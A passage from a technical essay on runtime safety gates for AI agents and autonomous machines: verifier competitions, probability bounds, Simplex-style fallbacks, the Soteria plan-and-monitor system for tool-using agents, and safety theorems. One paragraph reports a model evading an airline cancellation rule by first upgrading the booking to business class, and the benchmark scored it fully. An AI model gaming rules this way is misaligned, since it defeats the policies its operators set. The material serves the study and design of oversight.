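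If the gate stops branch and bound early, the highest upper bound among all the pieces is still a valid bound for the whole region. But the competition gives no credit for such a bound. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or refutation, loses 150 for an incorrect result, and gets nothing for a timeout.

In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or about 94%. The remaining 6% includes timeouts, errors and searches that gave up, and Ladner and colleagues do not report separate figures for them. The results varied greatly between tasks:

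| Task | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image recognition with a vision transformer | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
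| Image problems chosen for difficulty | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| All 24 tasks | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

The unsolved total includes one result that the organisers marked as incorrect. The overall success rate is high in large part because α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems from one sentence-classification task. Without that task, the rate falls to about 91%. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties.

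A runtime gate would probably do much worse than these figures suggest. The average time limit was about 141 seconds, roughly 1,400 times as long as the cart has for each decision. The collision-avoidance networks are small, with only five inputs, but α,β-CROWN's quickest proofs for them took about a quarter of a second after the organisers subtracted start-up time. Another tool, nnenum, completed some of the same proofs in under a tenth of a second, but the organisers marked 58 of its results across the competition as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The published counts don't show how many of these were unsafe cases declared safe, the error that would matter most in a gate.

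The competition is also a weak test of soundness. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT claimed to prove all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody refuted any of these proofs, and they may all be correct. But ACT had 10 incorrect results on other tasks, so I would not treat its extra proofs as settled without an independent check.

 

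Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is to require tools to supply proofs with their "unsatisfiable" answers, so that a separate checker can confirm them. Such checks matter more as AI systems start to write the verifiers. Two researchers built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, for two months. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers marked none of its results as incorrect.

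### Closing in on a probability

If the specification limits the probability of harm, the verifier can often use a Markov decision process as its world model. This process is a set of states with a choice of actions in each, and each action has known probabilities of leading to other states. Unless the system's later choices are fixed in advance, a cautious verifier assumes the system will make the most harmful ones.

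Interval iteration calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability of harm. The lower bound starts at 0 everywhere except in harmful states, where it is 1. The upper bound starts at 1 everywhere except in states from which harm is impossible, where it is 0. In each iteration, the verifier updates both bounds for every state by averaging the bounds of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If a state has several possible actions, the verifier uses the highest average.

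Suppose that after the proposed action the system is in a state where, at each step, it stays put with probability 0.9, reaches harm with probability 0.001 and reaches its goal with probability 0.099. It stops once it reaches either harm or the goal. The probability p of eventual harm satisfies p = 0.001 + 0.9p, so p is 0.01. After n iterations the bounds are:

- lower bound: 0.01(1 − 0.9ⁿ)
- upper bound: 0.01(1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 0.9ⁿ

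The lower bound is the probability that harm occurs within n steps. The upper bound adds 0.9ⁿ, the probability that the system is still undecided after n steps, as if every undecided case ended in harm. With a limit of 0.02, the gate's decision depends on when it stops the search:

| Iterations | Lower bound | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.3552 | Refuse |
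| 30 | 0.0096 | 0.0520 | Refuse |
| 43 | 0.0099 | 0.0207 | Refuse |
| 44 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | Permit |

The action is safe, so stopping at 30 iterations causes a false rejection. The lower bound is already very close to the true value by then, but the gate can't use it to permit the action, because the lower bound starts below 0.02 for any action whose harm isn't immediate, however dangerous the action is.

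For example, if the chance of harm at each step were 0.005 and the chance of reaching the goal were 0.095, the true probability of harm would be 0.05. After four iterations the lower bound would be only about 0.017, and a gate that treated it as an estimate would permit the action. After five iterations the bound would pass 0.02 and correctly refute the safety claim. A lower bound can therefore prove that an action is too dangerous but not that it is safe.

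Stopping when the numbers seem to have settled is also risky. Suppose the system stays in its current state with probability 0.999 and the other two probabilities are a hundred times smaller than in the first example. The true probability of harm is still 0.01, but the lower bound rises by only 0.00001 in the first iteration. A program that stops when the change is less than 0.0001 would then report a probability a thousand times too low. The upper bound would still be above 0.99, so interval iteration would show that the search was far from finished. Interval iteration would need 4,593 iterations to bring the upper bound below 0.02.

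The search also takes longer when the limit is close to the true probability. In the first example, a limit of 0.011 requires 66 iterations and a limit of 0.0101 requires 88. If the limit is exactly 0.01, the action meets the specification, but the search never finishes because the upper bound stays above 0.01 and the lower bound below it after any finite number of iterations. A verifier could settle this small example by solving the equation exactly, but exact solutions can require a lot of computation for large models. Operators can also avoid the problem by choosing actions that leave some margin below the limit.

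The upper bound may stay at 1 if the system could wait forever in a harmless loop, so the verifier should first find such loops and merge the states in each one. It should also round upper bounds up, because ordinary rounding could push a bound slightly below the true probability.

### Estimating harm from simulations

When a model has too many states for this method, a verifier can simulate it many times and count the harmful runs. This gives a statistical bound rather than a proof. With an ordinary 95% upper bound, 299 runs without harm are enough to claim that the probability of harm is at most 1%. The verifier needs 473 runs in total if one is harmful, 628 if two are, and 773 if three are.

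The 95% figure assumes that the designer fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose the true probability of harm is just over 1%, so the gate should refuse. If the verifier always does 299 runs, the gate would wrongly grant permission about 5% of the time. If the verifier instead checks after every run and stops as soon as the ordinary bound reaches 1%, the chance of a wrong permission rises to about 7.6% by run 473 and 10.7% by run 773. It keeps rising after that because each further check is another chance to stop on a misleadingly good result.

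A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of bounds, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them are correct. The gate can therefore check the bounds after any run and stop at any point.

One way to build such a test is to keep a score that starts at 1. For a limit of 1%, the verifier might multiply the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, after each harmless run, and by 0.2 after each harmful one. The verifier supports the safety claim once the score reaches 20. If the true probability of harm is 1% or more, the score does not grow on average. Because it also starts at 1 and never becomes negative, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of wrongly supporting the safety claim therefore stays at or below 5% no matter when the gate stops. Running the same test for every possible limit gives a confidence sequence.

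This protection requires more simulations. With these multipliers, the verifier needs 373 harmless runs instead of 299, and each harmful run adds about 200 more. The designer must also choose the multipliers before seeing the results.

A small limit on the probability of harm is a bigger obstacle. If each simulation takes a millisecond, the cart has time for at most 100 per decision, and even 100 harmless runs give an ordinary upper bound of about 3%. For a limit of one in a million, the verifier would need about three million harmless runs. Simulations also require a probability for everything that might happen, so they cannot by themselves show that an action is safe whatever a pedestrian does.

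The 5% error rate applies to each test separately, so a gate that allows retries should carry the old score forward or divide the permitted error among the attempts.

### Cheap checks first

Many verifiers try quick, incomplete checks first and use slower methods only if those are inconclusive. NNV, another competition entrant, first tests sample inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a rough set of possible outputs, then a tighter one, and finally uses exact analysis where possible.

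A cascade saves time on average if the quick check settles enough proposals. Suppose the quick check takes 2 milliseconds and settles 60% of proposals, while the full method takes 80 milliseconds. Running the quick check first reduces the average from 80 milliseconds to 34. It would save time even if it settled only 3% of proposals. But a proposal that needs both now takes 82 milliseconds, which can make its deadline slightly harder to meet. This matters less if the full method can reuse the bounds calculated by the quick check.

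The competition results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, give some idea of how much can be done with checks that need little compute. It searches for a counterexample, then tries two forms of bound propagation without any splitting. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems, nearly half, but 1,007 of these were refutations and only 544 were proofs, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN found. It proved 120 of the malware properties, one fewer than the winner, but none of the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet ones.

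Only the proofs would have let a default-deny gate permit more actions. A gate with little time may therefore do better to try the quick proof before looking for counterexamples. A counterexample is still useful if it ends a proof search that cannot succeed or helps the system propose a safer action.

Designers can also do some of the work before deployment. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) combines offline analysis with a reachability computation at runtime, and tests the method on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep upright. The abstract reports a usable region "227% larger" than with an earlier approach. The 2016 journal article of the same name describes the region as over twice as large, so the first figure may mean 2.27 times the size. It also reports running the computation on small embedded processors,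 and other researchers have since adapted the algorithm for one-tenth-scale racing cars.

A cascade is sound only if every check that can permit an action is sound. If SobolBox were the first stage, its mistaken approvals would take effect before any later stage could check them. A gate could still use it safely to look for violations, or to decide which proposals to send to a slower verifier.

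## What the system does when an action is refused

When the gate refuses a payment, it can withhold the instruction and leave the ledger unchanged. The supplier waits, and the agent can take a minute to work out another way to pay. But if the gate refuses a command to the cart and sends nothing in its place, the wheels may keep turning at their last speed, or the motor may cut out and let the cart coast, depending on how the manufacturer built the drive. The cart does something in every cycle even without a command, so a gate for a moving machine must have a replacement ready by the deadline for any action it refuses.

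Gao and colleagues' robot arm can hold still while the system queries its verifier again, but a software agent can't always wait. If the gate blocks an agent's next call halfway through moving a customer database to a new server, the company may be left with two incomplete copies. Like the cart, that agent needs a planned fallback.

### Recovering from a blocked call

After a refusal, a software agent still has a task to finish, and its next step depends on what the gate reports. If the gate proves that a payment breaks a rule because no open invoice matches the amount, the error can name the rule, and the agent can look for the right invoice. After a timeout, the gate has found no broken rule, so it can report only that the search ran out of time and which rule it was working on. The agent might then propose something easier to verify, such as a single payment instead of a script.

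*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) prepares for refusals by having the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph of steps, with at most one action on each link and conditions that decide which link to follow. The program verifier Dafny then tries to prove that every call meets the tool's input requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the company's rules. Dafny has 10 seconds for each state in the plan. If a proof fails, the planner receives the diagnosis and tries again, up to eight times. If some rules are still unproved after the last retry, the agent goes ahead with the strongest partly verified plan, and its prompt lists the unproved rules as warnings.

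This would fail open if the plan's proof were the only safeguard. But before each call runs, a separate monitor checks it against the rules, using a record of the calls so far. The monitor has the actual arguments and the earlier results, so it can check the record without a solver. A timeout in Dafny therefore leaves the agent with less guidance but does not let a forbidden call through.

One airline rule allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not already flown any part of it. If the agent tries to cancel first, the monitor blocks the call and returns an error that names the missing check. The agent also sees the remaining steps of its plan, so it can make the check and retry the cancellation. Soteria also has a stricter mode that runs only fully verified plans and blocks any call that is not an allowed next step, even a harmless lookup.

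An agent might instead look for a way around the rule. When He and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the airline's policy as text, with no gate, the model upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the model full marks. An error that names the rule could make such workarounds easier to find, so the specification has to cover the steps that lead up to an action and the action itself.

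Blocking an agent's calls also cannot make it take a step it has left out. One rule requires the agent to read back every file it writes. The monitor cannot enforce this by blocking the write, because the read comes afterwards. Soteria looks for the later step when it verifies the plan, and checks for unmet obligations when the task ends.

### How well agents recovered in tests

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service, and 43 from the Toolathlon benchmark involving files, documents and a command line. They compared it with three other guard systems and with no guard. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Each cell below gives the best success rate without Soteria, followed by the rate with it.

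| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

With Soteria, no agent broke a rule in any task. This shows that the monitor worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The result doesn't show whether the 98 formal rules captured the written policies; that judgment depends on the researchers' manual review.

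The success rates are more informative, since a monitor could achieve perfect compliance by blocking everything. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 38% of tasks with verified plans alone and 62% when the monitor also blocked calls. Counting tasks with violations, it completed 62% in both cases, so blocking did not reduce how many it finished. They did not test the monitor without a plan, so the experiment does not measure how much the plan helped agents recover.

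Recovery was harder on Toolathlon. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks but broke rules in 8 of those, leaving 5 clean successes. With Soteria it completed only 8 tasks, but all within the rules.

The main results come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%, against 48.0% for AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, and the confidence intervals overlapped. AgentSpec still let through an average of 4.4 violations per run. With fewer retries, then, Soteria kept its safety advantage but lost most of its lead in success rate.

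Planning also adds expense and delay. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guard. Median planning time ranged from 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per conversation turn, depending on the model. The slowest 1% of turns took roughly 5 to 8 seconds or more, which is a tolerable wait for a customer requesting a cancellation.

### Asking a person and buffering changes

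If an agent can't find a permitted action, it can hand the decision to a person. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, describes a gate based on his own company's software that does this for irreversible calls. The gate sends each one to a "broker", which may be a written policy, a remote service or a human operator. If the operator does not answer within the time limit, the broker refuses the call, so the human check also follows default-deny. For example, a payment that needs approval when the office is empty will not go out.

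If a call is reversible, the software instead holds the change in a buffer, then commits it or rolls it back. It classifies calls by the route they take, so a file write is reversible only if it goes through the buffer. A write to a remote store that the software cannot restore is irreversible. This classification is fast enough to do before a deadline because it doesn't require predicting each call's effects.

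A buffer could also give a slow verifier more time. The payment agent could prepare the payment and update a draft of the ledger while the search continues, and the software would commit the changes only after the verifier found a proof. If the search failed, the software would have to undo every later step that relied on the draft. The transfer itself would still have to wait for the proof, because the company cannot reverse it.

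Asking a person about every irreversible call soon becomes impractical. Metere argues that busy operators end up approving everything, so he would not require approval for calls that stay within the declared and checked limits of the instructions the agent is following. His experiments cover the gate's records and its detection of attacks, so they do not show how people respond to approval requests.

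Agents can also hand over work they could have done themselves. In the retail tests, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guard transferred 23 of the 114 tasks to a human. In one exchange it found the customer, the order and the product in 11 tool calls, then gave up before making the change. With a plan from Soteria, it completed the same exchange in 11 calls.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The cart cannot ask a person what to do in the next 100 milliseconds. The Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s, gets a replacement command from a second controller. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the machine. When necessary, a decision module switches to a simpler baseline controller that can keep the machine safe. Engineers prove the baseline controller and the decision module correct before deployment, so they don't have to verify the advanced controller.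 Dalrymple's backup policy has much the same role.

The decision module has to switch while the baseline controller can still recover. Checking that the machine will be safe at the end of the next cycle isn't enough, because the machine has momentum. A cart travelling at 2 metres per second, half a metre from a person, will not reach them within a 100-millisecond cycle, but if it needs a metre to stop, it is already too late to brake. Designers therefore work out beforehand which states the baseline controller can recover from, and the module switches before the machine leaves them.

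*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that if a machine's equations and limits are linear, designers can find a suitable baseline controller and switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem. There is no direct method for nonlinear machines. The controllers that work best in practice, such as neural networks and programs that solve an optimisation problem at every step, are also among the hardest to prove safe in advance.

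### Keeping a proved plan in reserve

Black-Box Simplex removes the need to prove either controller safe. The decision module stores a sequence of commands that it has already proved safe, and follows that sequence whenever it cannot prove a new one in time. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command for the current state.
2. The baseline controller builds a sequence that starts with this command and is meant to end somewhere safe.
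3. The decision module tries to prove that the sequence is safe from the current state. If it succeeds in time, the new sequence replaces the stored one. If it refutes the sequence or runs out of time, it keeps the stored one.
4. The module sends the first command in the stored sequence to the machine and removes it from the store. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it in every later cycle.
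5. The machine moves, and the next cycle begins.

A timeout therefore has the same effect as a refutation. A controller that crashes or enters an infinite loop also has this effect, if the module stops waiting for it after a fixed time. The stored sequence remains safe after the module removes a command, because the machine has just carried out that command and is now where the rest of the sequence starts.

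A command sequence passes only if, under every disturbance the world model allows, it keeps the machine safe forever, including while the last command repeats. A car's sequence might steer it to the side of the road and stop it, and a drone's might land it at the nearest emergency site. Aeroplanes can't stop in the air, so theirs might have them fly in circles that don't cross.

The advanced controller regains control as soon as a new command sequence passes the decision module's check. Mehmood and colleagues prove that it never loses control if a safe sequence always exists after its commands, the baseline controller always finds one, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence. A decision module with a deadline may reject a safe sequence because time ran out, and the machine then follows its older plan even though the new one was safe.

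### The cart's next 100 milliseconds

Suppose the cart is again travelling at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. It covers 0.2 metres in each 100-millisecond cycle before it brakes. Its stored plan is to keep driving until the current cycle ends and then brake, which takes 1.2 metres. To allow for the search time, the verifier uses the current cycle to check a plan that drives for one more cycle before braking, which takes 1.4 metres.

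What the cart does next depends on the distance to the obstacle, which is stationary here, and on whether the search finishes:

| Distance to obstacle | Result for the longer plan | Next cycle | If the cart then brakes to a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | Refuted | Brake | Stops 0.1 m short |
| 1.6 m | Proved | Drive on | Stops 0.2 m short |
| 1.6 m | Timeout | Brake | Stops 0.4 m short |

At 1.3 metres the refusal prevents a collision. At 1.6 metres the longer plan is safe, so refusing it after the timeout is a false rejection, but the cart slows only briefly if the next search succeeds. After one cycle of braking it is travelling at 1.8 metres per second and is 1.21 metres from the obstacle. Driving for another cycle at that speed and then braking would take 0.99 metres, so the verifier can approve this plan and the cart can stop braking. It halts only if the searches keep failing.

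### Tests with robots and aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex in two sets of simulations. In the first, robots start at rest around a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each has to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of another. The controllers choose new accelerations every 0.3 seconds by solving an optimisation problem that looks 10 steps ahead. To make the controllers unreliable, the researchers limited how long the optimiser could work on each problem.

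The decision module accepts a sequence if the robots stay far enough apart throughout and end on straight paths that do not cross, which they then follow forever. At step 11 of a run with seven robots, the baseline controller proposed a sequence with crossing paths. The decision module rejected it, and the robots safely followed the stored sequence instead. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected 10 sequences but returned control to the advanced controller afterwards. All 12 robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

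For the seven-robot case, the researchers also timed a check that allows for uncertainty. On a laptop, it took about 1.5 milliseconds with imprecise sensor readings and about 2 milliseconds with disturbances to the motion. Each step lasts 300 milliseconds, so these checks finished well before they could time out. The rejections Mehmood and colleagues describe involve unsafe sequences, so the experiments support the stored-plan method but do not test how it responds to timeouts.

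In the second set of simulations, F-16 fighters fly towards each other across a large circle. The advanced controller sends each aircraft straight across. The baseline controller consists of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers mainly intended it for encounters between two aircraft, so Mehmood and colleagues had each aircraft run the system against every other aircraft and follow its advice about the closest one. They required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the standard limit for a near mid-air collision.

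| Aircraft | Diameter of circle | Closest approach, original system | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the original system was safe but sent them on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to their direct routes. With 15 aircraft, they settled into something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In a test with seven aircraft, the original system let two of them pass within 277 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex avoided collisions whether the required separation was 1,500, 1,000 or 500 feet, and changing the separation only required changing that number in the decision module.

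The laptop used for the simulations could be too slow to check plans for 15 aircraft in real flight. The module checks a plan by simulating it, at about 55 times real speed for one aircraft. Simulating a one-minute plan for all 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. Fifteen similar processors working in parallel could do it in just over a second. If every check timed out, the aircraft would keep following their initial stored plan and safely fly in clockwise circles forever, without ever crossing.

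The aircraft simulations also leave out wind and sensor error. A single simulated flight is a valid check only if the aircraft behaves exactly as the model predicts, so a real gate would need the kind of reachability analysis used for the robots. That would take longer, especially with 240 state variables.

### Fail-safe trajectories for cars

*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff of the Technical University of Munich, describes a similar method for self-driving cars. A safety layer sits between the route planner and the controller that follows the route. The layer first calculates everywhere other road users could go within the traffic rules. If someone breaks a rule, the layer stops assuming that this person will obey it. It then takes the first part of the planned route, adds a fail-safe trajectory that leads to a safe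 state, and verifies the combination.

If the layer finds no new valid fail-safe trajectory, the car must follow the previous one. The car keeps this trajectory in redundant memory so that the trajectory is still available if the safety layer's computer fails, which may be why no new one was found.

Finding an escape route can take too long, and so can proving it safe. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff simplify the planning problem so that a program can solve it efficiently, partly by treating forward and sideways motion separately. This can produce a route that the car cannot drive if the manoeuvre combines hard braking with steering. They therefore stick to simple evasive manoeuvres and keep a safe fallback in case planning fails.

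They also wait to start the fail-safe trajectory until the last point from which a collision-free escape is guaranteed to exist. They do this so that the safety system interferes less, but the delay also gives the verifier more chances to finish. The cart could do the same. Driving for n cycles and then braking takes 1 + 0.2n metres, so if the obstacle is 3 metres away, the cart can store a plan that drives for five cycles and stops within 2 metres. Four searches in a row could then time out without making the cart brake, as long as the fifth succeeded. With people nearby, however, a longer plan is harder to prove safe.

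Pek and Althoff tested their method on a BMW 7-series, including cases where the intended motion came from random steering and acceleration commands. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for a guarantee they call "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The car may still be in a collision if another driver breaks those rules.

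### Trying the next-best option

When an action is refused, a system can try other actions before resorting to an emergency plan. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) uses an arbitration graph, in which separate components propose manoeuvres and a program called an arbitrator ranks them. The paper's version verifies the highest-ranked proposal first and, if that fails, tries the next. A car that cannot safely change lanes can therefore continue in its own lane.

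They demonstrate this in a driving simulator with a lane-change component they deliberately made too optimistic. Another car is approaching fast from behind in the target lane. Without verification, the car starts to change lanes after 1.9 seconds and crashes at 5.3 seconds. With verification, the arbitrator rejects the lane change because its fail-safe trajectory might run into the other car, and keeps the car in its current lane until the other car has passed.

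If none of the ordinary manoeuvres passes, the car first tries to continue the last manoeuvre it planned, which can be enough if a component has failed for only a moment. If that is no longer safe, it tries the stored fail-safe trajectory and, as a last resort, makes an emergency stop.

The published algorithm sets no time limit for these checks. If each took 30 milliseconds, the cart could finish only three in a cycle, and the first three options might all fail. A designer could limit the number of attempts and keep a proved plan in reserve in case time runs out.

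The emergency stop skips verification, so it is an exception to default-deny. Spieker and colleagues accept this because the system must always have something it can do, and they require the last resort to be simple and reliable. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. When a bug stops the character from heading for the nearest dot, the arbitrator checks a random move, rejects it because it would hit a wall, and leaves the character where it is. Staying still is safe here because the ghosts are far away, but it would lose the game if one were close behind.

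## Whether a safe fallback always exists

A system always has a safe fallback if it starts with one and replaces it only with another safe fallback. Mehmood and colleagues prove this for Black-Box Simplex, in which a decision module keeps a proved plan in reserve. The proof is short, but it assumes conditions that real machines and software agents often meet only in part.

### The safety theorem

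The theorem is about a system whose state changes once per step. The next state depends on the current state, the command, and a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The world model limits the disturbances to a set W. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit.

A sequence of commands is permanently safe from a given state if following it, and then repeating its last command forever, keeps every later state admissible under every disturbance in W. The theorem makes two assumptions about these sequences. The system starts with a permanently safe sequence in store, and the decision module accepts a new sequence only if it is permanently safe from the current state. Every state the system reaches is then admissible, whatever the two controllers propose. The proof is by induction:

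1. The stored sequence is permanently safe at the start, by assumption.
2. Suppose it is permanently safe from the current state at some later step. The decision module either keeps it or replaces it with another sequence that is permanently safe from the same state.
3. The system carries out the first command in the store. Because the definition covers every disturbance in W, the next state is admissible and the remaining commands are permanently safe from there.
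4. The store therefore holds a permanently safe sequence at the next step too, and the argument repeats.

This argument holds even if the proof search times out, because the decision module can always keep the old sequence. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will do any useful work. A decision module that rejected every new sequence would satisfy the theorem, and the machine would only ever carry out its first plan.

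### What the theorem assumes

The warehouse cart can satisfy the safe-start requirement by waiting in its charging bay with the plan "stay parked". An aircraft already in flight can't park, so Mehmood and colleagues gave their simulated F-16s an initial plan of flying in circles. If the gate loses its stored plan in a restart while the cart is moving, the theorem doesn't apply again until the gate has proved a new one.

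The decision module must never accept an unsafe plan, though it may reject safe ones. In the F-16 simulations, it accepts a plan if the aircraft keep their distance throughout and every pair has been moving apart for several seconds by the end. Once two aircraft flying straight at constant speed start to move apart, they never come closer again, so this check is enough for straight and level flight. However, it allows an aircraft to finish banked by almost 15 degrees, and a banked aircraft turns, so the argument also relies on the aircraft levelling out safely.

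The world model must be accurate, and the real disturbances must lie within W. In the earlier example, the verifier approved letting the cart drive on towards an obstacle 1.6 metres away, because the cart could stop within 1.4 metres if it braked at 2 metres per second squared. On an oily floor where it could brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it would need 1.73 metres and would hit the obstacle. Including weaker braking in the model would prevent this but would also make the gate refuse more moves on dry floors. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) notes that safety guarantees for self-driving cars also generally depend on an accurate model of the vehicle.

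The last command must also be safe to repeat forever, which is harder when disturbances never stop. In the simulations by Mehmood and colleagues, the robots' plans end with the robots drifting apart in straight lines. When the researchers timed a version of the check that allows for disturbances, they let each component of a robot's velocity change by up to 0.02 at every step. A steady push of that size could stop a robot drifting at its top speed of 2 within 100 steps, or 30 seconds, and then send it back towards the others. Under such disturbances, the plan would have to end with a controller that keeps correcting the robot's motion, which Mehmood and colleagues suggest as one way to extend the method.

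### States with no way out

Engineers often describe permanent safety with an invariant set, a set of states that the system can stay inside forever with the right commands. Suppose the cart is d metres from a stationary obstacle and moving at v metres per second. It needs v²/4 metres to stop, so the states in which d is at least v²/4 form an invariant set. Under full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the cart stays in the set.

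A state outside the largest such set is an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, two metres from a large wall. The vehicle has not hit the wall yet, but no command can prevent the collision. The region of such states grows quickly with speed. If the cart travelled at 4 metres per second instead of 2, its stopping distance would rise from 1 metre to 4.

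A moving obstacle makes the region larger still. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) shows that a robot moving at speed v, with maximum acceleration a, needs a distance of (v + w)²/2a if an object approaches at speed w. If a forklift approaches the cart at 1 metre per second, the cart needs 2.25 metres. It must brake to a stop, reverse until it matches the forklift's speed, and keep reversing for as long as the forklift keeps coming.

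A search that looks only a short way ahead can miss a collision. If the forklift is 2.2 metres away, a search that looks one second ahead finds that the cart can brake without a collision, but the two will collide after about 1.3 seconds even if the cart brakes and reverses as hard as it can. Fraichard therefore argues that a robot should generally reason over an infinite time horizon. When nothing else is moving, a search that covers the stopping time is enough, because the robot can stay where it stops.

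People are less predictable than forklifts, and *Motion Safety with People* concludes that a robot sharing a space with them cannot guarantee that it will never collide with them. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* uses a weaker guarantee, "passive motion safety", which means only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. A fallback that stops the cart can support this guarantee.

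A good safety record doesn't show that a robot always had a safe fallback. Fraichard examined tour-guide robots that had worked in crowded museums without noticeable collision problems, although their software didn't account for how people would move. He conjectured that the visitors had been avoiding the robots.

#### Making sure the next step has a plan

Recursive feasibility means that a planner that can find a valid plan now can also find one at the next step. A stored plan provides this automatically, but other designs need a separate proof. A safety filter, for example, solves an optimisation problem in every cycle to find the smallest change that makes a proposed command safe. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that limits on braking or steering, or conflicting constraints,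 can leave such a problem with no solution.

For any given limits on speed, acceleration, steering and obstacle speed, *SC3BF* (2026) proves that designers of one kind of vehicle filter can choose two parameters so that the problem has a solution at every state in the filter's safe set. The vehicle must still start inside that set, and the computer must find the solution in time.

The gate therefore has to refuse some actions that do no harm themselves. If an action would take the system to a state with no fallback, the gate has to refuse it beforehand, because refusals after that point can't help. If the search for a fallback might time out, the gate needs a proved one before it permits the action, because a fallback that exists may not be found in time.

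### When stopping does harm

When a proof search times out and the action is denied, a cart in an empty aisle can stop and stay stopped, and an invoice can be paid later. Other systems need a fallback that keeps working after the denial.

An aircraft can circle while it waits for a person to intervene, but if it circles near mountains, it may hit the ground. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies the idea of inevitable collision states to such flights. If the aircraft can keep repeating one collision-free circle, it is not in an inevitable collision state. A narrow valley may have no room for a circle, so the gate would need a proof of another way out before letting the aircraft enter.

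When the gate refuses to change a drug pump's dose, the fallback has to depend on the drug and the patient. If the drug is keeping up the patient's blood pressure, stopping the pump could make the pressure fall dangerously within minutes. Continuing at the last approved rate and calling a nurse would usually be safer, though only while the patient's condition stays much the same. Stopping the pump might be better if the drug is an opioid painkiller, which can slow the patient's breathing.

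Before an agent starts moving a customer database to a new server, the gate should have a proof that the agent can finish or undo the move from every intermediate state. This is easier to prove if the agent copies the data and checks the copy before deleting anything. Once customers start using the new server, the old copy goes out of date, so undoing the move also requires copying the new records back. The agent can no longer undo the move after deleting the old copy, so the gate should permit the deletion only if it has a proof that the new copy is complete.

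#### Harm by omission

Sometimes doing nothing breaks the specification. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, give the example of two connected water tanks. Neither may fill above 0.8 metres. If the water in the right-hand tank falls below 0.12 metres, it must rise to at least 0.3 metres within 30 time units. A fallback that shuts off the inflow would eventually break the second rule, because water drains constantly from the right-hand tank.

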